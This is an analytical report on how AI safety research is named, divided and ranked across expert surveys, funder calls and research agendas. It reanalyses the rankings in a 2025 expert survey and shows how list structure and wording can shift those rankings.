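A much larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would surpass people at everything. A random group of 1,714 researchers answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 were asked about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

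The researchers combined the answers into a forecast for each milestone, with a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates record opinion in October 2023 and are out of date as forecasts, but the 69-year gap is still informative about the effect of wording. Occupations also should not have the later date, because machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed similar gaps, of 75 and 104 years.

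The wording of the definitions may not be the only cause. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Before answering the question about occupations, people predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that thinking about particular jobs may have changed people's expectations.

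The survey also contained a cleaner test, in which the event and its definition stayed the same and only the response format differed. Half of the AI researchers gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Because of this difference, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second.

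These results are good evidence that wording affects even AI experts' answers, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a priority survey. Predicting a date decades away is unusually hard, and a small change in someone's view of the pace of progress can move the predicted date by many years.

### How a survey described "AI safety research"

The question in the 2023 survey that most resembles one from a priority survey was about AI safety as a whole. Grace and colleagues defined "AI safety research" as any AI-related research that mainly aims to minimise the risks of AI systems, beyond what is already achieved by making the systems more capable. They gave four examples:

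- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

About 70% of respondents then said society should prioritise this research more than it already does.

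Half of the respondents saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing biases in AI models to make decisions fair. This did not change the results. The groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and with 1,329 respondents the true effect was probably smaller than about 0.15.

That experiment is one of the few randomised tests of how to describe AI safety research to AI researchers, and its result is mildly reassuring. But the added example was a small change, because it came after a general definition and four other examples, and respondents still rated the whole field as one item. If the survey had listed bias research as a separate area, they might have rated it very differently from the other examples.

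Readers also can't tell from the 70% figure which research respondents wanted. One respondent might have wanted more formal verification and another more work on bias, and each might have seen little value in the other areas.

### Names that experts read differently

Changing an item's name could have a larger effect than adding an example, because experts disagree about what the field's main terms mean. "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or to the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a particular set of safeguards for very advanced ones. Gekker and colleagues ranked clarifying terms ninth for cost-effectiveness on their agenda.

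Experts also disagree about how the terms relate. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety should cover unintentional failures and security should cover deliberate attacks, but notes that many people use the two words interchangeably. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment should not count as part of safety, because making a system do what its designers intend is different from making it safe. If a survey lists alignment under "safety", experts who accept that argument may understand the item differently from those who don't. Similarly, two experts who rate "AI security" 5 and 2 may differ only in how they define the term.

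These papers discuss terminology but do not test it. The closest experiments are several pilot studies that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran with the public. In one, about 1,400 American adults each read descriptions of eight causes, with one of two wordings chosen at random for each cause. One wording described work on AI risk as making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other described it as preventing threats that could lead to human extinction.

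Wording made little difference for climate change and pandemics but a large difference for farmed animals and the welfare of digital minds. Some causes were among the least popular with one wording and quite popular with the other. But the two wordings often described different activities, so people may have been reacting to the activities themselves. For example, "ending factory farming" is a more radical aim than reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms.

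In another of the studies, about 2,100 American adults saw the names of several ideas, their descriptions, or both. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" were among the best-liked names, but their ratings fell relative to those of other ideas when people also saw the descriptions. Most names got lower ratings on their own than with a description, apparently because more people stayed neutral about terms they did not understand. Rethink Priorities warns that the samples were only large enough to detect fairly large differences.

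AI experts know more of the vocabulary, but they don't all know the same terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on how familiar they were with various concepts, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". It classed "scalable oversight" as a term specific to AI safety, not a widely known one. If a priority survey uses that label without explaining it, some experts may choose the middle of the priority scale because they are unsure what it covers. Their answers would pull the average toward the middle, and an area that would otherwise rank high could fall below one with a more familiar name.

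Experiments on public messages about AI are less relevant. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while those about jobs and children had the most. The messages were about different dangers, so the results don't show the effect of giving the same research a different name.

### The missing direct test

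None of these studies randomly assigned different lists of research areas to AI safety experts, though such an experiment may exist. The surveys of AI researchers described above provide only indirect and mixed evidence.

These results are not enough to predict how experts would have rated evaluations if the list had also included interpretability split into five parts, or whether the best of three kinds of evaluation would score a tenth of a point or a full point higher than evaluations as a whole. Even the direction of these effects is uncertain, because extra detail can raise or lower a judgment.

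The list may also affect experts' ratings of their own area less than their ratings of other areas. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of rating, which takes many more experts than most priority surveys attract. Even if all 53 respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had rated the same item, a comparison of two random halves would reliably detect only differences larger than about half a point.

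## How surveys and agendas divide AI safety research

People who classify AI safety research divide it in very different ways. Some sort it by what goes wrong, others by stage of development, research method, threat, or whether researchers look inside the model. A survey based on one of these classifications uses the same divisions.

Any way of sorting research tends to split up work that serves several of its categories and keep together work that fits inside one. Tests for dangerous abilities usually target a particular threat, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so sorting by threat scatters them, while sorting by method can put them all under one heading. Interpretability could help with almost any threat, so a list of threats may have no obvious place for it.

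### From five problems to a grid

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) groups five problems by the source of the failure. Two come from giving a system the wrong objective, so that it causes harmful side effects or exploits a loophole in how developers score it. One comes from an objective that is impractical to check often, which makes it hard to supervise the system at scale. The other two concern learning. A system may do damage while it explores, or fail when conditions differ from those in its training.

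The five listed failures do not include interpretability, evaluations, multi-agent safety or fairness. But looking inside a model might reveal that it is exploiting a loophole, or explain why it fails in new conditions. A method's absence from a list of failures therefore does not necessarily mean that it has little value.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) sorted the field by what a defence does. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring research detects them, and alignment research steers what systems do. A fourth area covers hazards in the wider setting where people use the systems.

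By 2024, research agendas had become much more detailed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues, described 18 challenges in three groups: scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical problems. It also listed more than 200 research questions. A survey designer could use this document to present the same research as three items, 18, or more than 200.

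Interpretability and multi-agent safety were each one of the 18 challenges in the document that O'Brien and colleagues started from. They chose it because it gave a structured overview of safety problems specific to language models. Their own list has seven items on interpretability and six on multi-agent interactions.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also from 2024, covers technical tools that help governments and others oversee AI. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues sorted these problems by what overseers need to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim about it, and by whether the target is data, computing power, models or deployed systems. This grid suits a field where the same task takes different tools for different targets. A survey that used every combination would have many more items, including four for verification alone.

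### Dividing by stage

The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), discussed by more than 100 people from 11 countries at a conference in April 2025, divides technical research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment informs decisions about whether to build or release a system, development research makes the system itself trustworthy, and control research helps people monitor it and intervene after release. The document's model is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Its section on development follows the steps of safety engineering, which are to specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification.

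The stages overlap, partly because people disagree about what counts as the system. For example, improving an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is development if the system includes the filter, but control if the system is only the language model. An expert asked to divide money between development and control could count the filter under either, and the survey's organisers would not know which she had chosen.

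The document acknowledges that researchers use definitions and classification schemes that don't match. It does not claim that its own definitions are better.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides AI safety research into four parts, up from three in the 2025 edition. The new part, societal resilience, covers preparing society for AI failures and misuse and responding when they happen. The stated reason for adding it is that growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. The 2025 edition already covered most of this topic in sections on societal resilience and on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, but it placed both in the part on control.

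So "control" covers less in 2026 than it did in 2025, although its name is almost the same. If a yearly survey had asked experts to divide 100 points among the parts, control might well have lost points in 2026 just because two of its three sections had moved out. A reader could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in control.

The part on risk assessment, by contrast, shrank from seven sections to five. The 2025 edition had one section on auditing and benchmarks and another on dangerous capabilities, while the 2026 edition covers both in a single section on system evaluations. The science of measurement no longer has its own section. A survey that used section headings as items would have had fewer items on evaluations in 2026, even though the new edition discusses the problems of evaluation at length.

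### Dividing by method or by access to the model

Funders have a practical reason to sort research by method, because applicants propose a particular kind of work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas in five "rough clusters". The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, grouped the areas to make the list easier to read and said the clusters overlap.

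Two of the clusters group research by method. In adversarial machine learning, one team tries to make a model behave safely while another looks for ways to break it. Model transparency uses a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour. The third cluster, on sophisticated misbehaviour, groups research by type of failure, such as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The fourth covers work on principled theories for predicting what AI systems will do, and the last contains two areas that don't fit in the others.

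Open Philanthropy also says that its list favours areas its grant evaluators know well and isn't meant to be an objective list of the most important research. This suits a grant programme, since evaluators judge proposals better in fields they understand. In a survey, such a list would be a weakness because respondents' priorities would partly reflect what a few staff members knew.

The 2025 edition of a yearly review of technical AI safety sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. Its methods page, *Methodology*, explains how the team chose the divisions. In 2024 the main split was between controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025 it was between *black-box* work, which deals with a model's inputs and outputs, and *white-box* work, which uses the model's internals. The team changed the structure to keep up with shifts in the field, and says the agendas now depend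 more on the type of solution and less on charismatic researchers.

The review groups work into one agenda on the basis of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The resulting agendas differ greatly in size. One may be a close-knit programme at a single company, while the team describes another, iterative alignment, as enormous and leaderless. The number of agendas therefore does not measure how much research there is, let alone how valuable it is.

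The team split and merged many agendas by hand while writing the review. It also tried using AI to update the taxonomy from the papers, as well as automated clustering, but judged the results poor. If clustering had produced the same clear groups however the team ran it, survey designers would have had something close to a neutral list. The failure is only weak evidence that no such groups exist, because the team had not yet tried more specialised methods and AI models have improved greatly since. Even with a good clustering, someone would still have to choose how many groups to use.

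Evaluations got their own top-level section because there was so much work on them. This structure helps people find papers, but a survey that copied it could create a feedback loop. Areas with many papers would get many survey items, and the grouped-menu experiments suggest that people take separate items as a sign of popularity. Experts might then favour an area partly because it was already large.

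The review can list the same paper or person in several places, so the team doesn't have to force each piece of work into one category. These repeats help readers find papers. A budget survey can't allow them, because respondents could then allocate money to the same kind of research twice.

### Dividing by threat

The 2026 edition from Singapore also contains a second division of the same research. A note for policymakers regroups the priorities into seven policy areas:

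- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

Most of these are threats, though agents and open-weight models are technologies. A health ministry or a cybersecurity agency can find the problem it is responsible for much faster in this list than in one organised by stage of development.

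Evaluations take up much of the risk assessment part of the main text but are not listed as a separate policy area. Instead, six of the seven areas include some kind of model testing. Cyber misuse, for example, needs harder tests of hacking ability, while work on open-weight models needs tests of what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. An official ranking the seven areas would have no way to show that they cared a great deal about evaluations.

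The note recognises this difficulty and lists several directions that cut across every area, including agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators and shared reporting of incidents. A survey based on the seven areas would need extra items to cover these, and those items would overlap with the original seven.

### A list that mixes several schemes

The 105 sub-areas in the 2025 expert survey fall into 20 categories that follow no single scheme. Training and fine-tuning is a stage of development, interpretability is a method, robustness is a property developers want in a system, and cybersecurity for AI models deals with a threat. Other categories cover ethics and privacy, and the last collects safety research on systems other than language models.

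Mixing schemes lets each research community find its work under a familiar name, but it also makes some items overlap. One item, listed under robustness, covers defenses against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Another, listed under cybersecurity, covers ways to detect poisoned data. An expert could reasonably count the same project under both.

The survey listed only technical work on or close to the model, leaving out broader governance and policy. The researchers say their choices involved subjective judgment and a compromise between covering the field and keeping the survey manageable. They also hoped others would use the taxonomy to map the field, in which case its divisions could outlast the survey.

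### Five areas in five lists

Following the five research areas below through several lists shows how much the divisions matter. Interpretability, evaluations and multi-agent safety have appeared throughout. The other two are *AI control*, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around its safeguards, and *fairness*, which looks for and reduces bias against groups of people.

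The counts use the most detailed level at which each document names separate topics. Each area's count includes every topic under a heading devoted to that area or, if there is no such heading, every topic mainly about it. Tests of models appear under many headings, so the count for evaluations also includes topics elsewhere whose main purpose is to test or measure models. A topic can count toward two areas. The table also gives the heading under which each area appears.

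| Area | Expert survey (105 items) | Funder (21 items) | Yearly review, 2025 (about 70) | Singapore 2026, by stage (about 44) | Singapore 2026, by policy area (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7, in Interpretability, explainability and transparency | 7, in Model transparency | 14, in White-box safety | 1, in Development | Absent |
| Evaluations | About 13: 9 in two evaluation categories, 4 elsewhere | 1, in Sophisticated misbehaviour | 12, in Evals | About 10: 7 in Risk assessment, 3 in Development | No line, but part of six areas |
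| AI control | 1, in Robustness | 1, in Adversarial machine learning | 1, in Black-box safety | 2, in Control | 1, Loss of control |
| Multi-agent safety | 6, in Multi-agent interactions | Absent | 6, in Multi-agent first | 2, in Development | No line, but part of two areas |
| Fairness | 6, in Fairness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The number of items on interpretability ranges from zero to 14 across the lists. The funder's list and the survey's each have seven, which is a third of the funder's list and a fifteenth of the survey's. In the main text of the 2026 Singapore document, mechanistic interpretability is a single topic, next to one on studying models with the methods of psychology.

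The survey splits interpretability into seven parts. One covers the theory of how models represent concepts, another whether interpretability methods can be trusted, and a third how a model's internal workings develop during training. An expert who thinks checking the methods is urgent but studying development during training is a distraction can say so in the survey, but couldn't if interpretability were a single item.

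Most lists include AI control as a single item, but they rarely group it with the same topics. The survey puts it beside defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The two fit together because both deal with attempts to defeat safeguards. But experts rated only the sub-areas in categories they had chosen, so a control researcher who didn't think of the work as robustness would not have seen the item.

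The Singapore document uses "control" for a whole part, in the engineering sense of monitoring any running system and intervening when necessary. Only two of that part's five topics are about systems that might try to undermine their overseers. The other three include hardware that can prove who is running which model. The survey uses "control" much more narrowly, for a single item on its list.

### How firm the counts are

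The counting rule affects these numbers. Under other headings, the survey has three more items closely related to interpretability, such as changing a model's initial training to make the model easier to interpret. Including them would raise the survey's interpretability count from seven to ten.

Multi-agent safety is less clear-cut. The survey lists rules and incentives for groups of AI agents in a separate category, and the Singapore document covers similar work under societal resilience. Counting these topics would raise the survey's total from six to eight and the Singapore document's from two to four. In the yearly review, only two of the six agendas under the multi-agent heading are directly about aligning several AI systems. Others deal with the variety of human values or with fitting AI into human institutions.

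A different rule would therefore change many of the figures but not the main pattern. Interpretability would still be one line in one document and a large branch in another, and only one of the five documents would still have a category for fairness.

### One technique under four headings

The lists disagree about where particular techniques belong as well as about how many items an area should get. *Unlearning* is an attempt to remove knowledge or abilities from a model that has already learned them, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The four most detailed lists all include it, each for a different reason:

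- The survey puts it under training and fine-tuning, because it changes a trained model.
- The funder puts it under adversarial machine learning, because an attacker may try to recover what the model has lost.
- The yearly review puts it under black-box safety, while noting that some of the techniques use the model's internals.
- The Singapore document puts it under avoiding hazardous capabilities, and gives it a second topic under open-weight models, where anyone can try to retrain the model.

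All of these choices are defensible, but they may affect what experts consider when they rate unlearning. Experts may think about how well it works in normal use if they see it beside other training methods, and about attackers if they see it beside jailbreaks. The experiments on neighbouring questions suggest that this could change their ratings even if they all read the same description.

Research on a model's written reasoning is just as hard to classify. The funder's model transparency category includes both interpretability and work on getting models to do more of their reasoning in ordinary language. The yearly review classifies monitoring that reasoning as black-box work, because the monitor reads what a model writes and doesn't examine its internal state. Singapore's document lists the honesty and readability of written reasoning under control. Anyone adding up survey scores for "interpretability"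 would have to decide whether reading a model's account of its reasoning counts.

### What a missing area means

Most of these lists omit fairness, but this may reflect their scope rather than a judgment that bias is unimportant. The yearly review covers only work on preventing large unintended harms from very capable future systems, and the funder sought research on AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Bias in a hiring tool falls outside both. The Singapore document is broader and includes harms to children and to people's mental health. It mentions bias and inequality in several places but doesn't make fairness a separate topic.

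Only one of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas was about evaluations, but the funder had a separate call for proposals on evaluating what models can do, so most of that work did not need to be among the 21. A reader who compared only the main lists would also greatly underestimate how much of the funder's programme dealt with evaluations.

Respondents don't always know why an area is missing from a list. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. A survey that borrowed the funder's list would leave out nearly all capability evaluations for a purely administrative reason.

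### Ranks from different lists

Suppose two surveys question the same experts. The first uses the 105 sub-areas, and control mechanisms for untrusted models come 30th. The second asks experts to rank the four parts of the Singapore document, and control comes first. The experts may hold the same views in both surveys, because control in the second also includes ordinary monitoring, hardware verification and ways for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

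Converting ranks to percentiles adjusts for the length of a list but not for how broad its items are. An item ranked fifth is in the top 5% of a list of 105 and the top quarter of a list of 21, but the item on the shorter list is often much broader.

Comparisons are safer when two lists describe nearly the same work at the same level of detail. The survey has an item on defending against poisoning and hidden backdoors, and the funder has one on testing whether safety methods can catch backdoors. Even these two items could get different ranks from experts with the same opinions, because each is ranked against different alternatives. The survey's item is ranked alongside six kinds of fairness research and seven kinds of hardware security, none of which is on the funder's list.

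The lists could also push experts' answers apart if surveys used them to divide a budget. Take an expert who believes that interpretability deserves 20% of the money, and suppose she leans toward equal shares with a weight of 0.3, as in the earlier example about probabilities. If she counts as interpretability the items in the table, the model predicts that she would give it these shares:

| List | Interpretability's equal share | Predicted share of the budget |
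|---|---|---|
| Singapore 2026, by stage | 2% | 15% |
| Expert survey | 7% | 16% |
| Yearly review, 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| Funder | 33% | 24% |

Her answers differ by nine percentage points although her belief does not change. The calculation is only an illustration, since none of these lists came with a budget question and the weight for AI safety experts is unknown. It also assumes that she thinks interpretability deserves 20% of whatever each list covers. She might want to give it a larger share of the funder's list than of the survey's, because the funder's list leaves out fairness, privacy and hardware security, which the survey's list includes.

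## The list of 105 sub-areas in the 2025 expert survey

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues divided its 105 sub-areas into 20 categories of three to seven each. Each expert chose one or more categories and rated the sub-areas inside them, and no expert saw all 105 side by side. The list therefore influenced who rated each sub-area as well as what they rated.

These ten sub-areas had the highest promise scores, out of a possible 25:

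| Rank | Sub-area | Category | Importance raters | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 3 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | Domain-specific evaluation | 3 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | Domain-specific evaluation | 4 | 20.19 |
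| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | Agents | 9 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Domain-specific evaluation | 4 | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | Science of evaluation | 16 | 18.59 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Multi-agent interactions | 7 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | Multi-agent interactions | 7 | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | Cybersecurity for AI models | 4 | 18.06 |
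| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | Choosing values | 4 | 18.00 |

The top-ranked sub-area is research on predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow. All three people who rated its importance gave it a 5 ("strongly agree"). If one of them had chosen "agree" instead, it would have ranked third.

### How the researchers built the list

The researchers started from the 18 challenges in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) and drew on two other overviews of the field. In October and November 2024 they individually consulted about 15 specialists, who suggested additions, removals and rewording. A small group of experts tried out the survey in December.

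The survey gives some topics less space than Anwar and colleagues do, and others more. Their document treats jailbreaks as a whole challenge with at least seven sections, while the survey has one item on jailbreaks. Data poisoning, another whole challenge, became two items in different categories. Privacy has a single section in their document, inside a challenge about whether people can trust these systems, but the survey makes it a category with five items.

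The list also helped determine who was invited. The researchers chose example publications for each sub-area and mainly invited those publications' first authors. Dividing a field into more sub-areas would therefore tend to bring in more of the people who work on it. O'Brien and colleagues report that their outreach was roughly balanced across the categories but the replies were not. They wrote to another 45 experts in underrepresented categories before closing the survey in March 2025. In total, they invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part.

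Those 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each. The welcome page told them that each category would take around ten minutes and that completing one was enough. They could answer "I don't know" or skip any sub-area they were unfamiliar with.

This design avoids some problems found in other surveys. The items appeared in random order, so no area consistently benefited from being near the top. Experts who chose interpretability saw its seven items but not the six on fairness, so they couldn't infer from the number of items which field was more popular. They also didn't have to go through a hundred items, which might have tired them.

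### Areas that never got a rank

O'Brien and colleagues left out every sub-area that had fewer than three ratings for either importance or tractability. This removed 29 of the 105. Of these, 24 made up five entire categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. Another four were among the seven sub-areas in the category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling. The last was a domain-specific evaluation of whether models can carry out AI research themselves.

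These areas are unranked, which is different from being ranked low. The results don't show whether experts consider privacy research unimportant, because too few chose to rate it. The paper blurs this difference when it places all the multi-agent items "within the top 30 (out of 105 total)", since only 76 items had a rank.

Some of the missing areas might have ranked low, since the importance question was only about severe harm and experts may doubt that much fairness research would prevent it. Other areas might have ranked high, such as the ways to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands, which were part of the accountability category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which the centralisation of power was the second most common choice when experts named their three greatest concerns.

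Some of these items could have been ranked if the categories had been different. Fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had 20 items across four headings. If the organisers had used one heading, anyone interested in any of the four topics would have seen all 20, and more items might have reached three ratings. Having more items gives a field more chances to score highly, but dividing those items among several categories can remove the field from the ranking.

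### Average scores by category

O'Brien and colleagues publish scores for sub-areas but not for categories. The category averages below were calculated for this report from their published promise scores, with equal weight for each ranked sub-area.

| Category | Ranked sub-areas | Average promise score | Best rank | Importance raters per sub-area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific evaluation | 3 of 4 | 19.8 | 2 | 3–4 |
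| Multi-agent interactions | 6 of 6 | 17.5 | 7 | 5–7 |
| Science of evaluation | 5 of 5 | 16.5 | 6 | 14–16 |
| Agents | 4 of 4 | 16.0 | 4 | 6–9 |
| In-context learning, reasoning and scaling | 3 of 7 | 15.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Choosing values | 5 of 5 | 15.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Interpretability, explainability and transparency | 7 of 7 | 13.5 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Robustness | 5 of 5 | 13.4 | 15 | 4 |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 7 of 7 | 13.4 | 23 | 7 |
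| Cybersecurity for AI models | 6 of 6 | 12.8 | 9 | 4 |
| Training and fine-tuning | 7 of 7 | 12.4 | 27 | 4–5 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 of 5 | 11.8 | 32 | 9–10 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 of 3 | 10.8 | 56 | 4–5 |
| Theoretical foundations | 6 of 6 | 10.7 | 45 | 10–12 |
| General understanding of deep learning | 4 of 4 | 6.6 | 68 | 3 |

The top sub-area belongs to the category that ranks fifth, nearly tied with the sixth. Only three of that category's seven sub-areas have scores (21.25, 17.5 and 8.56), so its average is a poor guide to the field. A funder looking for one good project should care more about the best sub-areas than about the average. But a funder choosing a broad programme could reach quite different conclusions depending on which of the two tables they used.

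The category averages also show a small error in the paper. All five items in the science of evaluation category rank between 6th and 25th, so it matches the multi-agent category in having every item in the top 30. The paper states that only domain-specific evaluations match it, but one of those evaluations has no rank.

### A few people rated whole categories

Within most categories, the number of raters hardly varies between sub-areas. Each robustness item has four importance ratings, for example, and each hardware security item has seven. The simplest explanation is that the same people rated every item in a category, so ratings within it are not independent, and one group that tends to rate high or low can shift the scores of the whole category.

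The scores fit this pattern. Differences between categories account for about 63% of the variance in the 76 promise scores. Randomly sorting the scores into categories of the same sizes would give about 19% on average. Part of the excess probably reflects real differences in promise between categories, since research areas in one category have much in common. The rest could come from differences between the groups of raters, and the published averages can't separate the two.

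Health researchers usually avoid this problem. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, all the experts score the whole list, leaving blanks where they know too little (Rudan, 2025, *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*). A generous scorer therefore raises the scores of almost all the items.

In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) analysed the scores that 91 experts gave to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. The median total score was 72 out of 100 among experts based in low- and middle-income countries and 57 among those in high-income countries. If each group had scored a different half of the list, the ideas in one half would have had a large lead only because of who scored them.

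A much smaller difference would reorder the AI safety results. If the three or four people who rated domain-specific evaluations were half a point more generous on both questions than everyone else, correcting for that would lower the category's average from 19.8 to about 15.6 and move it from first place to sixth.

Experts may also favour the fields they have chosen to work in. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this, but they hoped that asking everyone about their own areas would at least spread the bias evenly. Some specialists gave their own field low scores. Theoretical foundations had ten to twelve raters per item, more than almost any other category, and came second to last.

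The Delphi study gives another hint that screening matters. Its experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, but chose their top concerns from all 24. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th as a concern. The two questions were different, however, so screening may explain only part of the gap.

### How many raters a ranking needs

Yoshida and colleagues also tested how many experts it takes to get a stable ranking. They drew random groups from the 91 scorers and compared each group's top 20 ideas with the full panel's. Groups of 15 typically shared 12 ideas with the full panel's top 20, and groups of 55 shared 15. The overlap grew little with larger groups. Groups of 45 were enough to rank all 205 ideas with a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full panel's ranking.

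Having 53 respondents may not be enough to meet that standard, because the health experts scored the whole list, while half of the ranked AI sub-areas had six or fewer importance raters, and 29 of the 76 had only three or four. The comparison is rough because the health experts mostly answered "yes" or "no" on five criteria, and the result comes from a single exercise. It still suggests that a minimum of three ratings is very low.

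Small panels tend to produce extreme averages, and they were more common at the ends of the ranking. Only three or four experts rated importance for 13 of the 20 sub-areas in the top and bottom ten, compared with 16 of the 56 in between. Some of the lowest scores are probably real, since four of them are for sub-areas in the general theory of deep learning, which has no obvious link to preventing disasters, but the exact order at either end is much less trustworthy.

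The sixth-ranked sub-area, which concerns hidden abilities that ordinary tests miss, has a much better-supported rating. Sixteen people rated it, more than rated any other sub-area, and they agreed closely. Its average importance rating is 4.38, with a standard error of about 0.15.

The choice of cut-off adds to the uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues' table of the 15 most promising sub-areas lists those with the highest promise scores. They say that each averages at least 4 on both questions, but two do not. Unexpected behaviour in groups of agents averages 3.86 for tractability, and research on how language models reason averages 3.5. Applying the rule as written also gives 15 sub-areas, but it replaces these two with communication between agents and *pluralistic value alignment* (designing AI to accommodate several value systems at once).

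### Do evaluations deserve six of the top ten places?

The paper's best-known finding is that six of the ten most promising sub-areas (ranked 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 6th, 7th and 9th) concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Evaluations may have ranked highly because the list included so many of them.

Counting generously, 12 of the 76 ranked items are mainly about testing or measuring AI systems. If ranks were random, evaluations would get

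10 × 12 ÷ 76 ≈ 1.6

of the top ten places. Six or more would turn up about once in 1,500 random orderings. The number of items alone therefore can't explain the result.

The averages, which do not rise just because more items are listed, support the same conclusion. The 12 evaluation items average 17.5, compared with 12.9 for the other 64, and all 12 are in the top 25.

The figure of one in 1,500 exaggerates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 12 items as independent. The six leading evaluations come from just four categories, and three of them are from a single category that only three or four people rated. Some respondents may also have rated more than one of the four categories. The result is more accurately described as up to four small groups of respondents, each of which liked at least one kind of evaluation.

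The finding holds even under a fairly harsh correction. If raters scored the domain-specific evaluations too generously by the half point described earlier, correcting for it would remove all three from the top ten. The other three evaluations would remain, which is still about twice as many as expected by chance. The correction would not affect the science of evaluation items, which had 14 to 16 raters each.

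Merging the 12 evaluation items into one and averaging their scores would put evaluations sixth. But a consistent expert should rate the whole area at least as important as its most important part. If the merged item had the highest importance rating of any evaluation item, 4.75, and the average tractability of the 12, it would rank third. Either way, experts would still appear to value evaluations highly, but evaluations would hold one place in the top ten instead of most of them.

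The count of six evaluations in the top ten also depends on how the researchers grouped the results afterwards. For that count they describe the top sub-area as forecasting, but they give the same sub-area as an example when they count nine approaches in the top 15 that emphasise "evaluation, detection, or monitoring". A conference version of the paper describes the leading areas as "early warning and monitoring of AI risks", a heading that is not on the list.

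### Where the categories begin and end

The paper's second main finding is that multi-agent interactions have become a critical area. All six items in that category rank in the top 18. But two of the three items in the survey's separate cooperative AI category also deal with groups of AI agents. They cover ways to design rules, incentives and communication for such groups, and rank 56th and 64th.

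If the survey had merged these two categories and the scores had stayed the same, multi-agent work would have averaged 15.2 instead of 17.5 and ranked sixth instead of second. Without the third cooperative item, on how people and AI work together, it would have averaged 15.7 and still have ranked sixth.

The separation may still have been reasonable, since experts may see more value in studying the dangers of interacting agents than in designing incentives for them. But "multi-agent research is a top priority" is too broad a summary of their answers, and readers could easily draw it from the category's name.

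Two of the most similar items on the list were in different categories and got similar scores. One, cyber evaluations, tests a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems, and the other, listed under cybersecurity, covers threat modelling and evaluation of cyber threats from AI. They came 5th and 9th, with the same tractability rating and importance ratings a quarter of a point apart. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that experts were responding to the work described and not just to its category heading.

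The cybersecurity category's results depend heavily on that one item. If the organisers had placed it with the other evaluations, the category's average would have fallen from 12.8 to 11.7, and its highest-ranked remaining item would have been 31st.

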